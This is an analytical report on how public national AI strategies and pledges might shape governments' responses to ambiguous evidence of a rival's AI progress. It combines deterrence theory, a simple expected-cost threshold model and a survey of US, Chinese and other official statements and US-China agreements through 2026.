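# Do national AI strategies and declared commitments constrain how states respond to unclear signs of a rival's AI capability?

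## How could a public pledge affect the response to an unclear signal?

Many governments treat artificial intelligence as a matter of national security, and many publish a national AI strategy. The strategy sets out what a country wants from the technology, what it will fund and regulate, and often where it aims to stand relative to other countries. Leaders add to these documents in speeches and joint statements. Some of these public statements are declared commitments, in which a government says what it will do, or keep doing, about a rival.

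Evidence about a rival's AI capability is often hard to interpret. Suppose an intelligence service reports that another country has an unusually large new computing site and that a well-known group of researchers there has stopped publishing. The country may be close to a military breakthrough, or a cloud company may be expanding and may have hired the researchers. A government that has promised to stay ahead of that country must decide whether to do anything. Its promise could change what it stands to lose by acting or waiting, and how likely officials think a breakthrough is. The promise could also have changed, well before the report arrived, what the rival built and what it let others see.

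### Deterrence and red lines

Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from the study of nuclear weapons. Deterrence is the attempt to stop another party from doing something by convincing it that it would lose more than it gained. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, follows the economist Thomas Schelling in treating deterrence as a combination of credible threats and assurances. Deterrence protects the status quo, whereas compellence tries to reverse something the other side has already begun. A government can threaten punishment, which would harm the rival for acting, or denial, which would make the act futile. The rival has to understand the threat, care about what it stands to lose and believe that the threat is serious. It also has to believe that it will escape punishment if it complies. This last condition is especially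 important when evidence is doubtful, because a government that strikes at a harmless programme has punished a rival that was complying, and other rivals may conclude that compliance won't protect them.

A red line is an act or capability that a government says will trigger a threatened response. Robinson, Diehl and Pack, in *Crossing the Red Line*, give two examples. President Obama threatened to retaliate against the Syrian government if it used chemical weapons, and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew a line on a chart at the United Nations to mark the stage of uranium enrichment beyond which he would not let Iran go. Enrichment is suitable for a red line because inspectors can measure it. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, criticises red lines for favouring tangible indicators and neglecting the rival's goals. Altman and Powers (2022), in *When Redlines Fail*,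 warn that an adversary can ignore red lines, though they do not think governments should stop drawing them.

AI looks like a harder case than uranium. Lonergan points out that a government trying to deter a rival from developing a future superintelligent system cannot yet describe that system concretely or name reliable signs that the rival is nearing a tipping point. Making such a threat also means assuming that there is a recognisable moment when a country goes from lacking the capability to having it. Lonergan thinks deterring particular uses of military AI in particular situations is more feasible, but even then the technology's opacity makes it hard to say what would count as a deliberate violation.

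Governments often leave the trigger or the consequence of a threat vague on purpose. *A Redline for Iran?*, by Brewer and Miller, quotes American statements that left both vague. President Biden promised that Iran would "never get a nuclear weapon on my watch", but didn't say at what point the United States would have to act. His special envoy, Robert Malley, said the United States would not "sit idly by" if Iran's advances got "too close for comfort". Nobody outside the administration could tell how close that was, and the statement left the response open. *Political 'red lines'*, an explainer from the German broadcaster DW, notes that the threatened consequences often stay vague even when a government has announced a line.

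Schelling's idea of "the threat that leaves something to chance" offers one reason to keep a threat vague. A state can frighten its opponent with the risk that a crisis will run out of anyone's control, without specifying what would happen. A few days into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, President Putin ordered a move to a "special regime of combat duty". According to *Escalation Management in Ukraine* (2023), the phrase denoted an unknown level of strategic preparedness. An opinion piece in The Hill also recommends a broad, vague marker, but for less confrontational reasons. It lets the other side back down without great loss of face and leaves more time for diplomacy.

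A government with doubtful evidence can avoid a strong response in different ways, depending on which part of its pledge is vague. If the trigger is vague, it can decide that nothing has crossed the line. If the trigger is clear but the consequence is vague, it has to admit the crossing but can respond mildly. Either choice can damage its credibility. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2012) accepted that the Obama administration would want some "constructive ambiguity" while it sought a diplomatic settlement with Iran, but observed that officials had described certain conduct as intolerable and then made no visible response to it. In the commentary's reading, this signaled that Washington would not necessarily act on its words.

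### Three kinds of pledge

Public commitments about a rival's AI take different forms, which affect the calculations later in this report. A position pledge is a commitment to maintain a position, such as a lead in AI, with no stated trigger. A conditional pledge is a commitment to respond in some way if a rival takes a stated action, called the red line. A restraint pledge is a commitment not to do something, such as attack a rival's AI projects. Its nuclear counterpart is a promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

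The most serious response a state could threaten in a conditional pledge is preventive action, meaning an attack or sabotage to stop a rival from gaining a future capability. Such threats are central to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. A position pledge contains no specific threat like this, but it may still put pressure on a government because almost any sign of a rival's progress can look like evidence that the pledge is failing.

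The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University explains the influence of public pledges through the idea of a costly signal, a statement or action that will cause the sender political, reputational or financial loss if it backs down. Scholars call this kind of public commitment "tying hands." Examples for AI include unilateral policy statements and votes in multilateral bodies. The penalty a leader faces at home for making a threat and not carrying it out is called an audience cost, and experiments can test whether it is large enough to matter. CSET also warns that a government can send a costly signal inadvertently. For example, an official may intend "we will lead the world in AI" as a slogan, but voters or allies may treat it as a promise.

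### What makes a signal ambiguous

A capability signal is any evidence about what a rival's AI can do or soon will do, whether or not the rival meant to send it. It is ambiguous when either a serious threat or something harmless could explain it.

One source of ambiguity is the possibility of deceit. *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), by the political scientist Robert Jervis, separates signals, which a state can send "on the cheap" and therefore can fake, from indices, which are too costly or too much a part of what the state is for it to fake. Snyder (2000) summarizes the argument in *Robert Jervis*. Later scholars speak of "cheap talk" and "costly signals". These terms can be confusing, since a "costly signal" is closer to Jervis's index than to his signal.

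A minister's boast about a breakthrough and a reassurance that a laboratory works only on medicine are both signals in Jervis's sense. The electricity a computing site consumes is closer to an index, because a government that wanted to fake it would have to build and power something very large.

Yet evidence can be hard to fake and still be ambiguous. The electricity shows that the site exists and runs, but not whether the machines inside are training a weapon or serving a chatbot. Lonergan stresses that AI is a general-purpose technology, that private companies rather than armies do much of the development, and that even engineers often cannot work out why a model produced a given output. A rival government may not know what its own companies' systems can do. Better protection against deception would reduce only part of the uncertainty.

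Whether something counts as an index depends partly on the observer's beliefs. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo 2013) gives the example of social unrest. An official who believes that leaders start foreign conflicts to distract from trouble at home will treat unrest in a rival country as a reliable warning that the rival is unlikely to have staged. An official who rejects that theory will learn nothing about the rival's foreign policy from the same unrest. The AI equivalent might be a sudden halt in publication by a rival's researchers, which would alarm someone who thinks that states hide their research before a breakthrough but would mean little to someone who thinks that companies publish less when they have customers.

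### How sure does a government need to be?

A government that faces an ambiguous signal can go wrong by acting against a danger that was not there, which is a false alarm, or by failing to act against one that was, which is a missed threat. Let a false alarm cost F and a missed threat cost M, and let p be the probability that the threat is real. If the government acts, it pays F with probability 1 − p, so acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. If it waits, it pays M with probability p, so waiting has an expected cost of pM. Acting is cheaper when pM exceeds (1 − p)F, which rearranges to:

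p > F / (F + M)

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the probability of a real threat above which a government prefers acting to waiting. It falls as the harm from missing a real threat grows, and rises as the harm from acting on a false alarm grows.

For example, if F = 30 and M = 70, the threshold is 30/100, or 0.30. These values are in arbitrary units and don't correspond to any real case. At a probability of 0.20, the expected loss is 24 from acting and 14 from waiting, so the government should wait. At 0.40, the expected loss is 18 from acting and 28 from waiting, so it should act.

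This simple version assumes that action against a real threat always works and has no added downside. Suppose sabotage would succeed only half the time. Acting on a real threat then avoids an expected loss of 35 instead of 70, and the threshold rises to 30/65, about 0.46. Anyone who doubts that sabotage would stop a rival's AI programme for long should want stronger evidence before trying it.

Suppose the government has also made a pledge, and breaking it carries a penalty of 20 in the same units. The pledge's effect depends heavily on when that penalty applies.

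If the government is penalized only for inaction that turns out to have been a mistake, M rises from 70 to 90 and the threshold drops to 30/120, or 0.25. If it is penalized for inaction whatever the truth, the expected loss from waiting is 70p + 20, and acting has the lower expected loss once p exceeds 10/100, or 0.10. Under a restraint pledge, a penalty of 20 for acting on a false alarm raises F to 50 and the threshold to 50/120, about 0.42. If the pledge has no exception for real threats, so that the same penalty applies whenever the government acts, the threshold reaches 0.50.

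| When the pledge costs the government 20 | Action threshold | Decision at an estimate of 0.18 | Decision at an estimate of 0.31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (no pledge) | 0.30 | Wait | Act |
| When it waits and the threat proves real | 0.25 | Wait | Act |
| When it waits, whatever the truth | 0.10 | Act | Act |
| When it acts on a false alarm | 0.42 | Wait | Wait |
| When it acts, whatever the truth | 0.50 | Wait | Wait |

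A pledge has a binding effect when it moves the action threshold by changing the losses from acting or waiting. In the example, a penalty of 20 for waiting lowers the threshold to 0.25 if it applies only when the threat is real, and to 0.10 if it applies either way. The first kind of penalty would have to be 200 to lower the threshold to 0.10, because a government that thinks the threat is unlikely expects to avoid it most of the time. If a penalty that applies either way reaches 30, the loss from a false alarm, the threshold falls to zero and the government does best to act on any signal, however weak.

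Much depends on what the audience for a pledge can find out, and when. Voters and allies who wait for the facts won't penalize a leader for waiting out a false alarm, but those who judge sooner may penalize hesitation whether or not the alarm is real. Early judgement seems fairly likely for AI, because outsiders might take years to learn what a rival's system could do, or might never learn it. The wording of the pledge also matters. A government that has promised to respond when a rival builds a computing site above a certain size may be penalized for inaction even if the site is harmless, because everyone can see that it was built. A pledge to stay ahead could work in much the same way, since a rival's apparent lead is enough to embarrass the government that made it.

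Part of the penalty for a broken pledge is the leader's private political loss, and a country has no reason to run a higher risk of false alarms to spare its leader embarrassment. Between 0.10 and 0.30 in the example, a leader who faces that penalty acts when the country would do better to wait. The counterargument is that a broken pledge also weakens the country's later threats, which harms the country itself and should count in the decision. Scott Sagan uses the term "commitment trap" for a threat made to deter that later pushes its maker to carry it out, but the term doesn't settle how much of that pressure is private and how much is national.

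### The same evidence, read differently

A pledge could also change how probable officials judge the threat to be on the same evidence, without changing the threshold they compare that estimate with. This is the reading effect.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows how a government's decision can depend on how officials read the evidence. Officials convert their prior probability of a real threat into odds, then multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be under a real threat than under a harmless explanation. Suppose the prior is 0.10, or odds of 1 to 9. If officials judge the evidence twice as likely under a real threat, the odds become 2 to 9, a probability of 0.18. If they judge it four times as likely, the odds become 4 to 9, a probability of 0.31. With the threshold still at 0.30, the government waits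 in the first case and acts in the second. Few people could say with confidence which ratio is right for an unexplained computing site.

In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), Jervis proposed that the more ambiguous data are, the more a person's theory influences how they interpret them. A pledge might supply such a theory. Officials who have spent two years telling the public that a rival is racing towards a dangerous capability already have an explanation for whatever the rival does next. A pledge could also have the opposite effect, because a leader who has promised to act but does not want to has a motive to find the evidence inadequate.

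Yarhi-Milo offers some evidence that expectations affect how governments interpret information about a rival. She used interviews and more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to examine how American officials under Presidents Carter and Reagan judged Soviet intentions, and how British officials judged those of Nazi Germany. The cases best fitted what she calls selective attention. On this account, leaders who already distrust an adversary tend to discount even its costly reassuring actions, and leaders in general give great weight to vivid impressions from personal meetings, while intelligence organisations attend more to military inventories. She studied long-term political intentions rather than technical capability, and left aside public statements that can generate audience costs, so her study does not show that a pledge affects how governments interpret such information.

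It also shows that a government may not have a single estimate. If intelligence analysts put the probability at 0.18 and the president puts it at 0.31, someone has to record both estimates.

Officials' estimate of the threat needs to be recorded separately from the decision because both effects can produce the same action. A government that attacks after reading a doubtful report may have thought the threat improbable but felt that its pledge left it no choice, or it may have thought the threat probable and forgotten the pledge. In the table, the government acts both when its estimate is 0.18 and its threshold is 0.10, and when its estimate is 0.31 and its threshold is 0.30. Only a separate record of the estimate would let an outside observer distinguish these cases. Preferably, officials would write the estimate down before anyone asked them what to do, since people who have made a decision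 have a reason to adjust their estimates to fit it.

A single estimate recorded after new evidence arrives does not show whether a pledge had already raised an official's suspicion or made the evidence look more damning. An official with a prior of 0.18 and a likelihood ratio of two ends up at 0.31, as does an official with a prior of 0.10 and a ratio of four. Distinguishing the two effects requires an estimate from before the evidence arrived. Yarhi-Milo describes a corresponding test from research on learning. In Bayesian models, people with different priors can reach different conclusions, but people with identical priors and identical uncertainty should respond in the same way to the same information. If they respond differently, and the only difference between them is that some have made a pledge, the pledge has affected how they weigh the evidence.

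### What the rival does about the pledge

A public pledge can change the evidence a government has to interpret, which the discussion so far has treated as fixed. Rivals hear the pledge too, and may change what they do, show or hide in response.

A conditional pledge may deter the rival, and if the government believes it does, unclear evidence should alarm it less than before it made the pledge. Suppose the pledge halves the probability that the rival is pursuing the forbidden capability, from 0.10 to 0.05. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of two should then raise the government's estimate to only about 0.10, instead of 0.18.

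Alternatively, the rival may continue its programme and conceal more of it. Suppose that a certain kind of activity is visible in 80 per cent of real programmes and 40 per cent of harmless ones, a ratio of two. After the pledge, governments with real programmes hide the activity more carefully, and it becomes visible in only 40 per cent of those as well. An observer then learns nothing from either seeing the activity or not seeing it. Before the pledge, not seeing it would have lowered a prior of 0.10 to about 0.04, but afterwards the probability stays at 0.10. The government that issued the pledge may not realise that it can no longer interpret the signal as it did before.

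A pledge's effect on a rival depends on whether the rival believes it. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, argues that even a threat made only in words can carry information, because a threat over one issue may rupture the whole relationship between two states. A state that cares little about the issue therefore has a reason not to bluff. The model also implies that a highly resolved state may hide its resolve to catch the other side unprepared. A rival's silence after a pledge could therefore mean that it has given up, or that it is determined and does not want others to prepare.

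The rival might also respond by speeding up its own AI work. Jervis defined the security dilemma as a situation in which any state's efforts to increase its own security reduce the security of others. A pledge to stay ahead in AI, backed with money, seems to fit this definition when the rival fears falling behind. Snyder reports a bias from Jervis's earlier book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), that would make this worse. Leaders tend to underestimate how far an adversary's actions are a reaction to their own. A government could pledge to lead, see its rival build more computing sites in response, and treat those sites as new evidence of hostile ambition. In the record, the government's estimate would rise after the pledge, as if the pledge had changed how it read the evidence, although part of the rise would reflect a real change in what the rival was doing.

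Experimenters can rule out the effect of a rival's reaction to a pledge by giving every participant the same invented intelligence report and varying only whether their government has made a pledge. Historical cases don't offer this control, because in a real crisis the rival has usually heard the pledge and had time to adjust to it.

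## What have governments pledged to do about rivals' AI?

The United States does not appear to have published a conditional pledge that names a rival's AI capability and a response to it. American leaders have repeatedly made position pledges instead. The best-known Chinese, Russian and British statements don't contain a conditional pledge either, though the evidence there is thinner. The United States and China have also started to make restraint pledges about military AI, but they describe these pledges in different terms.

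### American promises to lead

The Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) in July under the heading "Winning the Race". In its opening statement, President Trump calls it a national security imperative to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The first chapter adds that America "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world". Both are very strong position pledges, because the United States would fall short of them if a Chinese laboratory held the world's best model for a single month.

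The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (November 2025) is milder about AI. It calls for research spending to "preserve and advance our advantage" in military and dual-use technology, and lists AI among several fields that will decide future military power. A newspaper article carried by Magzter observed that the document never mentions a race with China for superiority in AI.

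The same strategy also makes a broader promise that could cover AI, saying that the United States "cannot allow any nation to become so dominant that it could threaten ...". This comes close to threatening preventive action, but the strategy gives no measure of dominance, and the response it describes is to work with allies and partners to maintain balances of power. Elsewhere it sets a high bar for intervening in other countries' affairs. Officials could therefore quote the strategy either to justify sabotaging a foreign computing site or to argue for waiting.

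The Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, uses the most urgent language. Its secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed an AI strategy on 9 January 2026 that orders the armed forces to accelerate "America's Military AI Dominance". The strategy treats military AI as a race that will last for the foreseeable future (Department of War, 2026). In it, Hegseth tells his commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", with alignment meaning how far an AI system does what its makers intend.

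In that sentence, Hegseth weighs two errors against each other, much as the action threshold does, but both errors concern American systems. He compares the risks of fielding them too slowly with the risks of fielding them before they are reliable, not the risks of missing a foreign breakthrough with those of attacking a harmless laboratory. An official who accepted his judgement would have a reason to speed up American programmes on weak evidence of Chinese progress, but would still need a separate argument for acting against Chinese programmes.

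Trump promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries" in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed in June 2026. The memorandum rescinded and replaced National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden had signed in October 2024. Sullivan (2024), in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, had announced Biden's memorandum as the country's first strategy for harnessing AI and managing its risks. That strategy lasted about twenty months, so a rival deciding how much weight to give an American AI strategy has to allow for the current president or the next one replacing it with a signature.

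### Orders to watch and report

American leaders have been much more specific about gathering evidence than about responding to it. The AI Action Plan recommends that agencies monitor foreign frontier AI projects that may matter for national security, as researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy noted when the plan came out. Trump goes further in NSPM-11, ordering the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing information on threatening foreign AI, including the hardware, the applications and the policies that govern them. The State Department must then work out how to share the findings with allies.

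These orders probably increase the number of ambiguous signals that reach officials. An intelligence service ordered to look for foreign AI projects will find more unexplained computing sites, even if the rival builds nothing new. That could happen without any official becoming more suspicious or more willing to act, so a rise in alarming reports after a pledge isn't good evidence of a reading effect.

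Officials following the Action Plan would also start from the assumption that, because America leads in AI, the risks in its own models are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon possess, according to a passage quoted in IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*. This is a sensible way to prepare for threats that nobody can yet observe, but it could mislead an analyst into treating a dangerous capability in an American model as evidence that China was about to have it too.

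U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) imposes the only legal duty in this group that mentions a rival's progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The section is part of the annual defence authorisation act, which became Public Law 119-60 in December 2025. It required the Secretary of Defense to set up a steering committee by April 2026, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must assess how adversaries may use AI over various periods, including "any pursuit or development" of AGI, and develop options for defending against an adversary's use of advanced AI.

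The deputy secretary must report the committee's findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The section expires at the end of 2027 and creates no obligation to respond. But the report could provide a dated official estimate of a rival's progress, written before any particular crisis, which is otherwise hard to get. Its usefulness will depend on how much of the estimate goes into the classified annex that the law permits.

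The US intelligence agencies released their annual threat assessment on 18 March 2026. It describes AI as a "defining technology for the 21st century", as quoted in Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). Presenting the assessment to a House committee the next day, Gabbard called China "the most capable competitor in this field" and said that it "aims to displace the US as the global AI leader by 2030" (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, 2026). Her second claim describes China's goal and doesn't show how close China is to reaching it.

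### The nearest thing to a red line

The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) comes closest to a conditional pledge. In it, the administration accepts that mutual restraint sometimes serves American interests, and promises to be ready to counter rivals through deterrence and defence "should adversaries abandon agreed restraint". The administration released the strategy on 18 August, and it was the first White House document with that title since 1995 (Willrich, 2026, *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy*).

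This sets out a condition and a response, but its examples are the bans on biological and chemical weapons and on placing weapons of mass destruction in outer space. None of them is an agreed restraint on developing advanced AI, so a rival does not yet have such a restraint to abandon.

The same strategy makes no threat about AGI. It says that approaching or achieving AGI "could present fundamentally new opportunities and threats", and it recommends leading in the field to reduce the risk that a breakthrough catches the United States by surprise. Agencies are to keep assessing new technologies, and those assessments will inform where the country competes, tries to deny rivals an advantage or accepts mutual restraint. The White House has therefore left the choice of response until after the evidence comes in, whereas a red line would commit it in advance. The strategy also says the United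 States "will not reflexively mirror" an adversary's offensive systems if it already has a cheaper defence.

Hegseth came closer to setting a red line in a speech. Asianet Newsable's *US to become 'AI-first' warfighting force to ensure military lead* (2026) paraphrases him as warning that no adversary must be allowed to exploit AI to threaten American national security or citizens. Taken literally, this would forbid what hostile hackers already do. It has no usable trigger or stated consequence, and it is hard to imagine anyone holding him to it.

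| American text | What it mentions about rivals' AI | What follows if a rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| White House, AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Foreign frontier projects to monitor | No stated response |
| White House, National Security Strategy, November 2025 | AI as a field that will decide military power | General promise to prevent dominance by others |
| U.S. Congress, Section 1535, December 2025 | Adversaries' pursuit of AGI | Assessment, defensive options and a report |
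| Department of War, AI strategy, January 2026 | Adversaries in a military AI race | Faster American adoption |
| White House, NSPM-11, June 2026 | Foreign AI that threatens the United States | More intelligence collection, shared with allies |
| White House, science and technology strategy, August 2026 | AGI as a possible source of new threats | Competition, denial or restraint, chosen case by case |

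A conditional pledge could be secret. Hegseth's strategy has a classified annex, and NSPM-11 ordered one within 90 days. But if a threat appears only in a classified annex, voters don't know about it and can't punish leaders for failing to carry it out. Nor can it deter a rival unless someone tells the rival privately. It could still affect officials who have read it and prepared to carry it out.

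### Chinese, Russian and British statements

China's best-known AI target is also a position pledge. In 2017 its cabinet, the State Council, set the aim of reaching world-leading levels in AI by 2030 and becoming either the world's main centre of AI innovation or one of its main centres, depending on the translation. The target has the same date as the one in Gabbard's testimony, but it doesn't mention displacing anybody. An American analyst who infers that China wants to displace another country may be right, but the "one of its main centres" translation supports that inference less well.

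Chinese officials have emphasised restraint and cooperation in international forums. In a 2021 position paper on military AI for a United Nations weapons conference, China urged countries, especially major ones, not to seek absolute military advantage through the technology. The appeal applies to China too, at least in principle, but other governments would struggle to show that China had acted against it without a way to distinguish absolute advantage from ordinary advantage. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China released in Shanghai in July 2025, sets out a programme for international cooperation in areas such as infrastructure, standards and safety. China does not threaten in either document to respond if a rival reaches some level of AI capability.

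Russia's most quoted statement on AI is President Putin's 2017 remark to students that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. The remark is a prediction, but it could make any rival's progress look alarming. Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 set a more modest goal, to make the country "an AI maker, not an AI taker". That goal is economic and gives little indication of how Britain would respond to a hostile state's AI.

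These are the prominent statements, and they omit much of what Beijing, Moscow and London have published. They show that other governments also make American-style position pledges, but they can't rule out that a ministry in one of the three capitals has made a threat tied to a rival's AI capability.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Peru in November 2024 and affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to a White House statement reported by the Slovak newspaper Pravda. This covers only one use of AI and does not limit the AI either country can build.

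Contacts became more frequent under Trump. During his visit to Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a protocol on AI best practices. The Cipher Brief reports that it was meant to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors, a danger both governments could discuss without accusing each other.

Xi's visit to Washington in September produced a more direct arrangement. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet announcing a bilateral channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The Chinese foreign ministry's account, as described in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, also included a mechanism for AI-related incidents and a dialogue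 in November, and added a plan for a memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries.

The two accounts match on the main points. Neither, as reported, includes a definition of an incident or a requirement that governments use the channel before acting. The channel could still be valuable when evidence is doubtful, because officials could use it to ask about a strange event instead of guessing. However, a reassuring answer would be a signal in Jervis's sense and would be easy to fake.

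On the day the two governments announced the channel, Trump renewed his pledge to keep the United States ahead of China in AI. CBS News quotes him telling reporters that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". He said it was leading China "by a lot" and put the lead at a year or more. The figure made his pledge easier to test, since people could see he was wrong if a Chinese model matched the best American ones within six months.

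Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, their third summit of the year. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), a report by the financial news site BigGo Finance. Trump said the two had discussed superintelligence without going into a specific definition, which makes it difficult to tell what the guardrails cover.

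Bessent gave the most concrete American account. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as telling the broadcaster CNBC that the leaders agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported a looser proposal about AI in general, rather than an agreement. It said Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control".

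If Bessent's version is right, this is a restraint pledge that extends the 2024 nuclear statement to other major military actions. It would be very hard to verify. A satellite can photograph a drone base, but it can't show whether an officer approved the targets or merely watched a screen. The reported agreement also doesn't restrict what either country develops, or protect either country's AI projects from sabotage by the other.

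The leaders also differed publicly over wider rules on the same day. Trump opposed global regulation that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported. A country that is behind gains more from rules that slow the leader, so this difference does not prove that China is the more restrained party. Trump had accused Beijing of that motive in September.

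### What a promise to lead can still require

A position pledge can commit a government to specific work on its own programmes. Hegseth ordered seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each under one accountable leader, with monthly progress reports and a first demonstration within six months. Each military department and command had 30 days to name at least three projects to follow these. He also wants AI suppliers to make their newest models available to the armed forces within 30 days of public release. Officials who miss one of these deadlines have to explain it to a superior, which may constrain them more than voters do.

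Funding is less certain. Hegseth's strategy cites funds that Congress had already provided and promises substantial investment in computing. The Cipher Brief argues that the budget did not match Washington's AI declarations, and that Washington has been trimming some of the agencies and funding lines they depend on. NSPM-11 depends on available appropriations and creates no right that anyone could enforce against the government in court.

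Export controls offer a better test of whether the pledge constrains policy towards a rival. The *AI Action Plan* calls for stricter enforcement of controls on AI computing hardware and for closing loopholes in the controls on chip-making equipment. A few months later, after a summit with Xi, Trump agreed to a one-year suspension of a rule that extended restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, MeriTalk reported. Three days after publishing the National Security Strategy, he announced that the chipmaker Nvidia could begin selling powerful chips to China. Just before the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips again.

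The promise of dominance remained in place throughout. Supporters of chip sales can argue that Chinese dependence on American hardware preserves the lead, while opponents can argue that selling the chips will end it. Because the promise fits both policies, it does little to determine which one a president chooses, and he can trade away a control without admitting that he has broken his word. Two bills that The Cipher Brief described as pending in May would reduce that freedom. One would have Congress review advanced chip sales to adversaries, and the other would create a legal framework for dealing with Chinese copying of American models.

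Responses like these also have small downsides compared with sabotage, so a government may choose them on weak evidence whether or not it has made a pledge. In the earlier example, a real threat does 70 units of harm and the threshold for sabotage is 0.30. Suppose extra research spending costs 2 units whether or not the threat is real, and reduces the harm from a real threat by 20. If p is the probability of a real threat, the spending is worthwhile when 20p exceeds 2, which means when p exceeds 0.10. At an estimate of 0.18, a government with no pledge should increase its spending but not sabotage the rival's computing site. To show that a promise to lead had a binding effect on the budget, an observer would have to show that the government spent more than it would have spent on the same estimate without the promise.

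## How clear is the evidence about a rival's AI, and how has it been read so far?

Estimates of America's lead over China in AI varied widely in 2026. Trump put it at a year or more. A testing body in his Commerce Department had estimated about eight months that spring, and in July a Washington correspondent wrote that the lead seemed to have shrunk to weeks. The AI being compared was on public sale, which makes it about the easiest kind to judge. A government worried about a secret project would have much less evidence.

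### What an outside government can observe

Physical things are the easiest to watch. Satellites can photograph a data centre and its power supply, and trade records show roughly how many advanced chips a country has bought. Job advertisements and research papers show whom a laboratory employs and what its staff study, at least until the staff stop publishing. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), notes that the proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies mainly on observing computing power, chips and data centres, though it also mentions the activities of a developer's scientists.

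A released model is better evidence, because anyone can give it tasks and score the results. Many Chinese companies also publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A foreign government can run these "open-weight" models on its own computers for as long as it likes.

None of this reveals what a laboratory has built and kept secret, which algorithms it uses, or what its government intends. Even the location of the work can be hard to establish, because companies can rent computing power abroad and a photograph of a data centre won't show who has rented it. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, trains its models on rented computing power and prefers providers outside China, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

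Companies sometimes hold evidence that intelligence services lack. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a more capable one, whose owner may notice the traffic. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, said in September 2026 that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, and blamed Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. A government that uses such records is relying on evidence from a competitor of the accused companies.

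### Arnold's four observability problems

Arnold thinks poor observation is MAIM's critical weakness, because a state must recognise a rival's bid for dominance to sabotage it at the right moment. He divides this difficulty into four problems.

Chips and data centres indicate how much AI a country could train, but they are weak proxies for its AI capability because progress also depends on better algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning from less data. Arnold imagines American officials ordering sabotage after seeing China stockpile chips, when China was only preparing a national cloud computing service. They could also miss a new model design that needed no new data centres.

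A laboratory might make and use a breakthrough before a rival clearly understands it. Arnold worries more that both governments would know this, giving each a reason to attack early because it expects the other to do the same. The strength of this argument depends on how abruptly AI improves in the final stages of development, which nobody can yet observe. Officials had months to choose a response to the Chinese releases described below.

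*Dispersed development.* Many laboratories, some with several sites, are harder to watch than one national project. In November 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, judged a Moonshot model to be the most capable from China at its release. By May 2026 CAISI described a model from another Chinese company, DeepSeek, that way, and in July Moonshot drew the world's attention again. An intelligence service that concentrated on one of these companies would have been watching the wrong one for part of that time.

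Spying on a rival's AI laboratory can alarm the rival, because an agent with enough access to judge the laboratory's progress could probably also steal its methods. The rival can't easily tell monitoring from theft, and may respond with more secrecy or with false information that makes its programme look weaker than it is. The United States and the Soviet Union tolerated some of each other's spying during the Cold War, but Arnold doubts that AI rivals would necessarily do the same.

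### How far behind is China?

Several organisations use test scores to estimate how many months one country's AI models are behind another's. If a Chinese model released in April performs like an American model from the previous August, China is eight months behind on that test.

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) into a single index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, or six if the open model had to outscore the older leader rather than come close enough that chance could explain the difference.

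Epoch's gap is between open and closed models. It resembles a gap between China and America because Chinese companies made the strongest open models in that period, but an American company could shrink Epoch's gap immediately by publishing its model's weights.

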